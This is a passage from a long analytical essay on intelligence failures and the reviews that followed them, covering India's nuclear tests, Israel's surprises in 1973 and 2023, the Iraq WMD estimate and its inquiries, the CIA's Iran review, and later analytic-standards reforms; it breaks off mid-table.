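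In late November, Howard Stoertz, the CIA officer who had reviewed the missile-gap estimates, helped host a meeting of more than 30 analysts and managers. According to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation Intelligence* (1976), the participants broadly agreed that recent criticism was valid. Four organisations still shared the work with no full-time coordinator, much the same problem that reviewers had described more than two years earlier. The CIA did not open a centre for nonproliferation until 1991.

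### India in 1998

Between the two failures, in late 1995, the agencies did detect Indian preparations for a test at Pokhran, the site of the 1974 explosion. American diplomats protested, and India held off. Best (1998) writes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that many observers credited the protest. The protest may also have taught Indian officials what American satellites could see.

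In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party took office after promising to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Indian leaders assured American visitors that they planned nothing hasty. On 13 April the CIA suggested in a paper that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent. India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May.

George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report remains secret, but he described his findings to reporters. He thought American officials had expected the BJP to behave like a Western party, which might drop a campaign promise once it saw the consequences. The table compares his findings with those from 1974.

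| Problem | Reviewers in 1974 | Jeremiah in 1998 | What became of the earlier remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | India ranked low | Hostile "rogue" states drew coverage away from India | Partly kept up: the agencies watched Pokhran regularly, but not constantly |
| Photographs | Interpreters never studied images that analysts had requested | The agencies collected far more images than analysts could read | Not kept up, or overtaken by the volume of images |
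| Coordination | Each office relied on another to find the evidence | Too few officials had authority to direct collection across agencies | Partly carried out, with a nonproliferation centre from 1991 |
| Human sources | Spies deserved more emphasis | Human intelligence was "seriously limited" | Little sign of lasting improvement |
| Intentions | Analysts studied what India could do more than what it meant to do | Analysts doubted that the BJP meant what it said | No sign of lasting change |

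The post-mortems on India's 1974 and 1998 nuclear tests made similar recommendations, and Richelson calls their findings "strikingly similar", but the failures differed. Before the 1974 test, analysts had stopped paying attention. In 1998 they were watching the right site with much better satellites, but they misjudged a new government that was hiding its preparations. Jeremiah blamed Indian secrecy and American shortcomings about equally.

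Jeremiah's method also gave him an advantage over the people he was reviewing. He had ten analysts study the evidence for about five days, while one analyst had regularly covered the subject before the test. His team found signs that something might have been happening, but he acknowledged that similar activity had gone on at the site for years. The signs would therefore have been much less striking to someone who did not know the date of the test.

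Tenet replied at once in the *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), writing, "We did not get it right. Period." He accepted every recommendation and told Joan Dempsey, his new deputy for managing the agencies, to plan how to carry them out. But Congress had created Dempsey's post and three assistant posts in October 1996, 19 months before India's tests, to improve the coordination that Jeremiah found lacking. Best reports that changes of director and a dispute over Senate confirmation had kept Dempsey's post empty until May 1998.

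### The conception of 1973

Israeli military intelligence had an unusually well-placed source in Egypt, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of the former president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Documents he supplied helped convince analysts that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple its air force. The analysts also believed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis came to call this pair of beliefs "the conception".

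The Israelis believed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range weapons. This described Egyptian thinking well until late 1972, when President Sadat decided to fight a limited war without them, using Soviet anti-aircraft missiles to protect his troops. American analysts held much the same belief. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher whose essay Bruce (2016) reprints in *Analyst, Thought Leader, Teacher Extraordinaire*, adds that Egypt deliberately encouraged it.

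Within seven weeks of the Egyptian and Syrian attack, the Israeli government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its first report, issued in April 1974, the commission found that intelligence officers had received plenty of warning in the days before the war but had used the conception to explain it away, treating Egyptian preparations as an exercise. It also found that Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had no adequate basis for promising the army enough notice to call up its reserves.

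Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Southern Command, interpreted the preparations correctly. In the week before the war, he wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on.

The commission recommended removing Zeira, three other intelligence officers and the chief of staff, David Elazar. It declined to judge ministers' political responsibility, leaving that to parliament and the voters. Many Israelis thought this allowed the politicians to escape blame, and Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned within days of the report.

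### What Israel changed

The commission thought military intelligence had too much control over the national estimate. It recommended a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry and a new one in the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. Israel made both changes, although military intelligence kept the leading role.

Military intelligence also set up an office to act as devil's advocate, nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Experienced officers there wrote papers against the prevailing view and could send them directly to the head of military intelligence. A separate procedure let analysts of any rank send a written dissent past their own commanders, an option Siman-Tov had lacked.

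All this was a real change in practice, but it is much less clear whether it made estimates more accurate. In November 1977, days before Sadat flew to Jerusalem to seek peace, Israel's chief of staff warned in a newspaper interview that the offer might be a cover for war. One mistaken warning proves little, but this was the kind of error people make when they are determined not to repeat their previous one.

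### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 several thousand attackers led by Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel. More than 1,200 people died. The army published summaries of its own inquiries in February 2025 and admitted that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians.

Its investigators described another conception. Senior officers believed that the fighting of May 2021 had deterred Hamas, which now wanted calm and economic benefits for Gaza, and they expected intelligence to warn them of any large attack. There was some evidence that Hamas was deterred, because it had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group, Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. Like Sadat's attachment to long-range weapons, this restraint seemed to confirm a belief about what the enemy wanted, but Hamas was using the time to prepare.

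Israel had obtained Hamas's plan of attack before the October 2023 attack. Israeli intelligence officers called it Jericho Wall, and The New York Times reported in November 2023 that it was about 40 pages long. Under the plan, Hamas would fire rockets, use drones to disable cameras and automated guns along the border, and send fighters through the fence to overrun military bases. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported in March 2025 that it had received versions in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated them as a threat to prepare for. Army officers mostly saw the plan as an ambition beyond Hamas's abilities. They thought an invasion might come through up to eight points on the border, but the attackers used about 60 routes.

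Junior staff took the danger more seriously. Soldiers who watched the border cameras reported unusual training. In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote that a Hamas exercise closely matched the captured plan. According to The New York Times, a colonel responsible for Gaza praised the work but considered the scenario imaginary, and the analyst wrote back to disagree. On the night before the attack, officers learned that Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. The group's members had done this before without attacking, and commanders did not put the border forces on full alert.

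The devil's advocate office still existed, though some accounts say it had lost staff and standing since the 1970s. Israeli press reports say its head warned in September 2023 that the prevailing view of Hamas might be wrong. Both could be true, since an office can write a good paper without having the standing to get a commander to act on it.

In November 2025 a committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general who once led Southern Command, reported on the quality of the army's inquiries and judged some of them inadequate. The committee blamed long-standing failures across the army and emphasized the mishandling of Jericho Wall. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered a further investigation of the plan and called for an inquiry from outside the army.

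### The dispute over a state commission

At the end of November 2026, Israel still had no state commission on the October 7 attack. Under a 1968 law, the cabinet decides whether to set one up, and the president of the Supreme Court chooses its members. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister at the time of the attack, would not agree to this arrangement. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) traces how he moved from promising full accountability in October 2023 to demanding a panel split between coalition and opposition representatives.

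Netanyahu's supporters argue that the head of the Supreme Court cannot be neutral because the government spent much of 2023 trying to reduce the court's powers. Some bereaved families also oppose a state commission. They accused its supporters of seeking a political outcome and asked for an independent panel acceptable to both coalition and opposition (Israel National News, *Bereaved parents hit back at Eisenkot over October 7 probe*, 2026). Other bereaved families and opposition politicians accuse Netanyahu of wanting a whitewash (Jaffa, *No October 7 inquiry before elections, Israeli government tells High Court*, 2026). They do not want people who may share the blame to pick the investigators.

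The second group has the better argument. A panel with equal numbers from each side could easily deadlock over the conduct of ministers, which the army's inquiries could not cover. Agranat's commission was much harsher on generals than on ministers, so the precedent doesn't suggest that judges are bound to be hard on governments.

In July 2026, Israel's government told the High Court that it had not had time to pass its own inquiry law and that judges should not rule during an election dispute (Bandel 2026, *Government tells High Court it 'didn't have time'*). In September, the court postponed its decision until after the election and asked for an update by 15 January (Bandel 2026, *בג"ץ* ["High Court"]).

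On 25 November, the new parliament gave initial approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill that would create a five-member commission with a budget of seven million shekels (about $2 million). The bill must still go through a committee and three more votes, according to the Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). Netanyahu, now a caretaker prime minister, opposes it. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that Gadi Eisenkot, who has the task of forming the next government, has pledged to set up a commission. Eisenkot also has a stake in the result, because he was chief of staff in 2018, when an early version of the Hamas plan reached the Shin Bet.

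The bill requires an interim report within a year, so Israelis may not read one until about 2028. The Agranat Commission published its first report less than six months after the 1973 war began. Critics quoted in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) fear that evidence will be lost and testimony confused. They have good reason, because people's memories of their own forecasts shift once they know the outcome.

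### Did the reforms decay, or could they never have worked?

The decay of reforms explains little about the repeated failure to foresee India's nuclear tests, because the agencies had barely acted on the 1974 recommendations by late 1976. The better satellite coverage that revealed India's test preparations in 1995 did last, but it may owe more to progress in satellites than to the review.

Decay may explain part of Israel's failure if the devil's advocate office had lost its standing. The rival research units had a different weakness. The Mossad worked mainly abroad, and the two services that mattered most for Gaza, military intelligence and the Shin Bet, both believed that Hamas was deterred. If two services each have a 20% chance of missing an attack and their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they rely on the same assumption, both may miss it nearly 20% of the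 time, so the second service adds little protection.

The Unit 8200 analyst spoke up and got an answer from a colonel, but that isn't enough to conclude that the reforms worked and commanders ignored them. Nobody has published a count of how many dissenting papers Israeli analysts wrote over the years and how many proved wrong, so no one can say how much weight a sensible commander should have given to this analyst's paper.

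Commanders could have acted without believing the analyst, though. Even if they had put the chance of a mass attack in the coming year at only 2%, with 1,200 lives at stake the expected loss would have been 24 lives that year, which would have been a strong reason to keep more troops near the border. Israel's reforms gave dissenters a way to be heard but did not require anyone to prepare in case they were right.

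The most pessimistic view is that no reform can remove this kind of error. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Davis, in the essay that Bruce reprints, compares mental biases to optical illusions, which people keep seeing even after someone explains them. He recalls a supervisor of CIA analysts in 1973 saying they had decided to wait for a particular sign before raising the alarm. When it appeared, they waited for another, then a third, and by then the war had begun. Davis also thinks experts are especially slow to notice a break with the past because they have the most to unlearn. But he does not want analysts to work without settled beliefs, since those beliefs are usually right and nobody could write a report without them.

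Davis thinks some failures are avoidable. For these he would blame analysts who skipped their normal methods, managers who put other priorities ahead of better ones, and leaders who put politics first. He would "blame history" only when no available method would have worked. By that standard, the American failure of 1974 was avoidable, because someone could have asked the interpreters to look at the photographs. The misreadings of Sadat, the BJP and Hamas are closer to unavoidable, because in each case analysts relied on a belief about an opponent's intentions that had served them well for years.

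A repeated failure is also weaker evidence against a reform than it seems. Suppose Israel's reforms had halved the yearly chance of a disastrous surprise, from 4% to 2%. The chance of at least one in the next 49 years would still have been about 63%, compared with 86% without the reforms. These two pairs of failures are also a biased sample, because a review that prevented a second failure would not have produced a pair.

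The record therefore best supports a mixed answer. Agencies can fix problems such as neglected photographs and missing coordinators, though Indian agencies were slow to do so. Mistaken beliefs about what an opponent wants are much harder to prevent, and Israel's experience suggests that authorized dissent is not enough. Since 2023, Israeli commanders have said they will prepare for what an enemy can do, regardless of intelligence about its intentions. That would make the next wrong estimate less dangerous, but it is expensive and relies on the worst-case reasoning that Kent warned against. No army can afford to guard every border against everything its neighbours could do, so someone will still have to judge which threats not to prepare for.

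## What did the Iraq weapons reviews establish, and what did they miss?

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no active nuclear programme and no chemical or biological weapons beyond some old, abandoned shells. Six major official reviews in the United States and Britain later established that the agencies had very little good evidence and had not made this clear to their readers. The reviews were less successful in showing that better analysis would have produced the right answer, and most did not examine how political leaders had used the intelligence.

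### The estimate and what inspectors found

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. The committee's account, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (2004), records that the agencies had never before written an NIE devoted to that subject.

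The table compares the main conclusions in the CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002) with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

| Judgement in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Iraq had not restarted the programme |
| Iraq was making chemical agents again and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq had no stockpile and had destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 |
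| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make more | It had neither |
| Iraq was developing a drone, probably to spread biological agents | The drones had other purposes |
| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's 150-kilometre limit | Correct for some missiles |

The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Yet they also wrote that they had little specific information about the chemical stockpile and lacked specific information on "many key aspects" of Iraq's programmes. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch between their confidence and the information they said they had.

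Prewar analysts were closer to the truth about what Saddam Hussein wanted. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it reported in 2004, concluded that Saddam meant to resume his weapons programmes once international sanctions ended. Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, according to Petersen's *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (2017).

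The agencies were slow to accept that they had been wrong. In August 2003, George Tenet still insisted in his *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (2003) that "we stand by the judgments in the NIE". Long after the estimate's conclusions had begun to prove wrong, one of its main drafters told a presidential commission that he would still give it an A.

### How one man's story became a fact

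The claim about mobile biological plants came mainly from Curveball, the American name for an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. From 2000 he told German intelligence officers that Iraq had fitted out trucks to make biological agents. In 2011 he admitted that he had invented the story.

According to Jervis (2010) in *Why Intelligence Fails*, American analysts never saw a transcript of what Curveball said. He spoke little German. His German handlers summarised their interviews with him, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) summarised those summaries, and the analysts worked from the DIA's versions. The Germans kept Americans away from him, claiming incorrectly that he spoke no English and was anti-American. The one American who met him came away doubting his reliability.

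No one had properly checked Curveball before the estimate. The WMD Commission, in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), criticised DIA for not even trying. The CIA's clandestine service knew most about spotting fabricators, but Curveball was not its source, and it began to vet him only in late 2002. Some of its officers apparently thought analysts could validate him by checking whether his reports fitted the other evidence.

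Curveball's reports fit analysts' expectations, partly because American specialists already believed that countries were moving biological weapons work out of large fixed plants. The analysts reasoned in a circle, trusting him because he confirmed their beliefs and then becoming more confident in those beliefs because of his reports. When overhead photographs seemed to contradict one of his main claims, they attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception.

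The October estimate stated that "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW [biological warfare] agents", without explaining how heavily this claim relied on one man whom several intelligence officers distrusted. The CIA's public paper that month, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), sounded more certain still. It dropped the words "We judge that" from the opening statement that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes.

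Poor descriptions of sources also made the evidence look broader than it was. *A Holistic Vision for the Analytic Unit* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2006) explains that CIA officers often described the same source differently in different reports, so analysts thought separate sources corroborated each other. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that the mobile plants exist, and each report is three times as likely if they do. Four independent reports would raise the probability to about 99%. If all four repeat one man's story, the probability should rise only to 75%.

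In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. He had spent several days questioning intelligence officials about his speech, but CIA officials did not tell him of new doubts about Curveball. When one officer raised such doubts, his boss replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

### What the reviewers could ask

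The reviews differed in how much their authors could see and whose conduct they could examine.

| Review | Who conducted it | Access | Main finding | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr group, from June 2003 | Former managers of analysis, at Tenet's request | Intelligence reports and interviews | Technical analysts worked apart from Iraq specialists, and their view came to dominate | Covered intelligence work, and reported to the director responsible for it |
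| Senate Intelligence Committee, July 2004 | Senators and staff | Intelligence reports and more than 200 interviews, but not the president's daily briefs | Most key judgements went beyond the underlying reports | Left policymakers' use of intelligence for later |
| Butler review, UK, July 2004 | Five senior figures under a former head of the civil service, Lord Butler | Secret intelligence and private testimony | The government's public dossier put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear | Concentrated on systems, and did not judge the decision to go to war |
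| Silberman–Robb (WMD Commission), March 2005 | A panel appointed by President Bush | Thousands of documents, including daily briefs, and hundreds of interviews | Analysts treated assumptions as conclusions and hid how little they knew | Had no authority to study how policymakers used intelligence |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, June 2008 | Senators and staff | Leaders' speeches and the intelligence available at the time | Leaders' claims about weapons mostly matched the intelligence but left out disagreements; claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda did not match | Covered public statements, not private decisions |
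| Chilcot inquiry, UK, July 2016 | A panel set up by Prime Minister Gordon Brown | Government papers, including Tony Blair's notes to Bush, and about 150 witnesses | Britain went to war before exhausting peaceful options, and Blair presented the threat with unjustified certainty | Did not rule on whether the war was legal |

The reviewers largely agreed that the intelligence drew on too few human sources, relied on unstated assumptions, and was presented with too much certainty. The WMD Commission also found that the president's daily briefs had been more alarmist than the NIE. The briefs repeated claims under striking headlines, which made a few sources seem like many. The Senate committee could not have discovered this in 2004, because the White House had refused to give it the briefs.

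The commissioners also rejected the excuse that the agencies had written the NIE in a hurry. Haste may have made the wording worse, but analysts had been making most of the basic errors in earlier reports for years, and no one corrected them in the five months before the war.

Political leaders strongly influenced what reviewers could ask, a problem familiar from the 1962 reviews of the Cuba estimate. Bush appointed the WMD Commission and set its terms. Voters re-elected him in November 2004, before any official review had examined how his administration used the intelligence. The Senate committee took almost four more years to compare leaders' statements with the evidence, and most of its Republican members voted against the resulting report.

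Chilcot's panel had much more freedom, but it reported 13 years after the invasion. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) found that the panel's account of the run-up to war contained little that scholars did not already know, though he admired its detail. The panel recorded, for example, that British intelligence thought a source's description of glass spheres full of poison gas was credible, while noting that the spheres closely resembled a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*.

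### Did politicians press analysts for the answer?

The analysts who worked on Iraq's weapons all told the WMD Commission that political pressure had not changed their judgements, but few people would readily admit that it had. When a Senate interviewer told Richard Kerr, who led the CIA's internal review, that the committee could not find any analysts who had felt pressured, Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

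A critique from the Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball. The commissioners described the episode almost 200 pages into their report, just after finding no evidence of politicisation. Jervis thinks their account lacks detail, but he also heard hints in confidential interviews that managers had moved some people.

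Critics also point out that the estimates lost their caveats. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, in a passage reproduced by the website 911plus, note that much of the chemical and biological evidence in 2002 resembled that in a December 2000 assessment, which had included caveats that were later dropped. Jervis attributes the differences between the estimates mostly to new reports, including Curveball's. Those reports explain why the agencies became more worried, but not why they dropped the caveats.

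The most quoted evidence of pressure is a remark by Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. After visiting Washington in July 2002, he told colleagues that "the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy". Jervis argues that Dearlove meant the supposed link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, since British and American intelligence already agreed about the weapons. That reading is reasonable, but Dearlove had just mentioned both terrorism and WMD, so he may have meant the weapons too.

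Jervis's strongest evidence against the pressure theory comes from comparisons that the official reviewers mostly neglected:

- Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes.
- American agencies resisted intense pressure to endorse a working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.
- They warned, without being asked, that governing Iraq after an invasion would be difficult.
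- The State Department and the Air Force, which belonged to departments heavily involved in policy, both dissented from parts of the estimate.

These comparisons make it unlikely that political pressure created the belief in Iraq's weapons, though the pressure probably discouraged people from questioning it. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes in more than 700 inspections before the war, but American and British intelligence did not reassess their conclusions. Jervis suspects that by then many officers had realised the war would happen anyway and had stopped examining the evidence carefully. He admits this is conjecture, but it fits the reply to the officer who doubted Curveball.

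Officials could also mislead the public without changing an estimate. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), officials at first spoke as if all experts agreed that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. Several government analysts said they were under pressure not to object in public. The NIE included objections from the State and Energy Departments, so readers of the secret document knew more about the disagreement than the public did.

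### Jervis's case against the reviews

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied the Iraq failure for the CIA before publishing his account. He considers the official explanation almost as flawed as the estimate, partly because the reviewers, like the analysts, accepted a plausible story without testing it.

Jervis first objects that the reviews rarely compared cases. The Senate committee blamed "groupthink", a term psychologists use for the pressure to agree in small, close-knit groups. Jervis points out that many of the analysts worked alone or in large groups whose members kept changing. If the senators meant only that too many people agreed, they needed to show that analysts agree less when they are right, which Jervis doubts.

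This criticism is less fair to the WMD Commission, which also studied Libya, where the agencies had judged the nuclear and chemical programmes correctly. But in their overview the commissioners attributed that success mainly to new ways of collecting information, so it is unclear whether the analysts had reasoned any better.

Jervis's second objection is that the reviewers treated a wrong answer as proof of a bad method. He asks whether they would have written the same reports if soldiers had found the weapons. The sources would have been just as thin and the assumptions just as poorly explained, but hardly anyone would have complained. He thinks the Senate committee was most at fault because it almost always equated a reasonable inference with a correct one. It also criticised conclusions for resting on "analytical judgments", although analysts can seldom do without them.

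Some people who were right had not read the evidence more carefully than the analysts who were wrong. Both relied on what seemed plausible. The State Department's analysts, for example, rejected reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger because they thought Iraq would not risk a deal that was bound to be discovered.

Jervis argues that analysts read ambiguous reports as signs of weapons largely because it was plausible that Saddam had them. He had used chemical weapons against Iran, had hidden programmes from inspectors, and had both the money and a motive to rebuild them. He was also obstructing the UN at the risk of being overthrown, which made little sense if he had nothing to hide. Analysts would reasonably have interpreted an intercepted order to remove all traces of chemical weapons from a military base quite differently if it had come from Canada.

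Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction while persuading the UN that he did not. Some of his scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed this explanation for Iraq's behavior before the war, even if an analyst had proposed it.

Jervis faults the analysts for failing to consider other explanations, ignoring the significance of missing evidence, and never testing their belief that Iraq was hiding its programmes. He says they should also have separated what their sources reported from what they inferred from Saddam's past. He argues that doing all this would have made them less confident but should still have led them to conclude that Iraq probably had active programmes. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil lawsuit,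 which needs only a balance of probabilities, but too weak for a criminal conviction.

Jervis also thinks that analysts had learned too much from earlier failures. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and were determined not to do so again. The Rumsfeld Commission made matters worse in 1998 by criticising the agencies for assuming that hostile countries could not adapt equipment bought for another purpose. He believes this criticism was one reason analysts were too ready to believe that the aluminium tubes, which were really for artillery rockets, were for a nuclear programme.

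### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

The WMD Commission accepted much of this argument. Its members thought that an estimate based openly on Saddam's past conduct "would still have been wrong, but it would have been far more defensible". But they wanted analysts to be willing to say when they had too little information to judge. Petersen quotes the Commission as calling the failure to do so "far and away the most damaging" weakness it observed.

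State Department analysts came close to this in October 2002. They thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons but called the evidence "inadequate" to show that he had restarted a full programme. Jervis regards this as a less confident version of the majority view, because the analysts did not conclude that Iraq had stopped. But for someone deciding whether to start a war, being unable to tell whether Iraq was rebuilding its programme is very different from believing that it was.

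The commissioners also argued that someone who knew Iraqi politics well might at least have asked whether Saddam was bluffing. Martin Petersen, a former senior CIA officer who had asked Jervis to study the case, agrees that the main failure was in understanding Saddam. He thinks the new structures, procedures and training that the commissioners recommended did not address it. But governments in the Middle East, which should have known Saddam better, had made the same mistake, so regional expertise might not have been enough.

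Jervis's claim is more convincing for October 2002 than for March 2003. Suppose analysts had put the chance of hidden weapons at 90%, then learned that a winter of inspections had found nothing. They should have lowered the probability to about 82% if they thought inspectors would miss real weapons half the time, or to about 47% if they thought inspectors would miss them only one time in ten. The British had some reason to discount the inspections, because inspectors had followed up only about half their leads. But analysts who assumed Iraq could hide everything would have stayed at 90% no matter how many sites inspectors searched.

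A less confident estimate might also have mattered politically. Jervis thinks Bush would have gone to war anyway. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) reports a related point from Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, that the president was not stopped by the agencies' view that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States with such weapons or give them to terrorists unless the United States invaded. But Jervis accepts that Powell, many Democrats and many Labour members of parliament might not have supported the war if they had known how little Iraq had. A less confident estimate could have influenced at least some of them, even if the agencies had still thought the weapons probably existed.

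### The earlier review of Iran

Jervis had found a similar weakness in the CIA's reasoning more than twenty years earlier. In November 1978, after riots in Iran led the Shah to install a military government, the head of CIA analysis, Robert Bowie, asked Jervis to find out why the agency had been so slow to see the danger. Devlin and Jervis (1979) reviewed the CIA's work from mid-1977 to early November 1978 in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, which they finished after the Shah had fled.

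The CIA's analysts had believed that the Shah would use massive force if the unrest seriously threatened him. Because he had not, they concluded that he was still in control. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that the Shah was in serious danger, and was 90% sure that he would crack down if he was. Seeing no crackdown would then lower the first estimate from 20% to about 2%. The reasoning was sound if the analysts were right about the Shah, but they could find out that they were wrong only when the crisis was already severe.

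They also believed that the opposition was too diverse to stay united, another belief that events could disprove only when it was too late. The Iraq analysts later made a similar mistake when they treated a failure to find weapons as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden them.

The analysts did not know that the Shah had cancer and wanted to leave his throne to his son. Jervis later suggested that the Shah avoided a crackdown partly because it would have made his son dependent on the army.

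The CIA also knew little about the opposition. It had only two political analysts working on Iran, and the field staff obtained just one of the widely available cassette recordings by Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution. Even so, a daily intelligence summary reported in January 1978 that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, according to the Center for Israel Education's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*.

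Devlin and Jervis made the same case for comparison that Jervis later made about Iraq. They recommended that the CIA also study false alarms and correct forecasts. They thought the people who had been right about the Shah might simply have had a low opinion of him for years and wrongly predicted his fall before.

Their review had political limits too. Bowie told Jervis to focus on the analysts and not to examine American policy or the embassy's work. Jervis also removed most of a section about the American embassy, which was urging the Shah to liberalise while CIA analysts expected him to use force. He feared that someone would leak the section and critics would use it against President Carter.

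Jervis heard nothing from the CIA for months, not even a thank-you. When he visited about six months later, a senior manager promised to invite him to a retreat where managers would discuss the findings, but no invitation came. He had worried that readers would find the review too lenient, but he heard rumours that the CIA's leaders considered it extremely harsh and at first let only top officials see it.

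In December 1979 Bowie's successor, Bruce Clarke, circulated the review to some managers and urged analysts to draw lessons from it. The CIA later used it in training courses, and friends told Jervis that it had a noticeable effect there. About thirty years later, Jervis read the comments of the CIA's own reviewers, which were less encouraging. One reviewer complained that Jervis had criticised managers without establishing what they had done. Only one asked how the CIA should fix the problems, and he had no suggestions.

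## What did the reforms after 2004 change, and did estimates improve?

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI). It also revived the idea of a permanent office to review finished analysis, which had failed in the 1970s. The rules that followed gave American analysts a common vocabulary and required them to account for their sources. There is little evidence that these rules made judgements more accurate, and the best-known technique that analysts learned in the same years has done badly in experiments.

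### From the Act to ICD 203

Much of the Act responded to the attacks of September 2001. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) credits the 9/11 Commission with prompting the creation of the DNI's office and the National Counterterrorism Center. The 2002 Iraq estimate also strongly influenced the Act's passages on analysis. According to the National Intelligence University, a government college for intelligence officers, it was one of several estimates in which the agencies had stated their confidence without explaining it.

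Under the Act, the DNI had to make a person or office responsible for analytic integrity. That person or office would regularly review finished papers and report to Congress every year, but was barred from helping to produce any particular paper. The reviews had to cover whether analysts had described the quality of their sources, expressed their uncertainty, separated evidence from assumptions, and considered alternatives where appropriate. Those who reviewed the Iraq estimate had found fault with it on all four counts. The Act also required someone to hear analysts' complaints about politicisation or poor methods. This role became the analytic ombudsman, now called the ombuds.

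The Office of the DNI (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in June 2007. It contained eight standards of tradecraft, the intelligence term for professional method, and the first four came from the Act. A revision in January 2015 added a ninth. Under the current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
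2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show why the paper matters to its reader;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgement has changed, or that it has not;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where appropriate.

The seventh standard addresses the old problem of analysts changing their minds without saying so, as happened in the 1962 Cuba estimate. Only the eighth concerns whether a judgement is true, which is usually impossible to grade on the day a paper appears. ODNI does tell analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and asks them to be precise enough for someone to check later.

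A companion directive, ICD 206, covers sourcing. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to include a short statement of which sources matter most to the main judgements. Such a statement in 2002 could have shown how much the claim about mobile biological plants depended on Curveball. It would not have helped where analysts had mistaken one source for several.

Each agency must also run a programme to grade its papers against the standards. ODNI's deputy director for mission integration runs another across all the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress. The ombuds reports to the same deputy, though ICD 203 guarantees the ombuds's independence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 2026 the deputy, Will Ruger, also effectively led the National Intelligence Council. Ruger therefore supervised some of the most important papers as well as the people grading them. The arrangement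 may have been lawful, because the Act lets the head of the review office have general management duties, but it weakened the separation Congress had wanted.

### Britain after Butler

Tony Blair's government accepted the conclusions of the Butler review. Butler's committee wanted analysis to become a profession with its own career structure, and in 2005 the government appointed a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis (now Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment) to oversee training and methods across departments. Butler had also recommended that the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves Britain's main assessments, be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", probably in their last job. That recommendation addressed political pressure more directly than anything in ICD 203, which makes independence the analyst's duty.

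The professional head's office later issued common analytical standards and a probability scale. The table shows the British scale beside the American one, which ODNI added to ICD 203 in 2015. American analysts may use either of the two terms in each row.

| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
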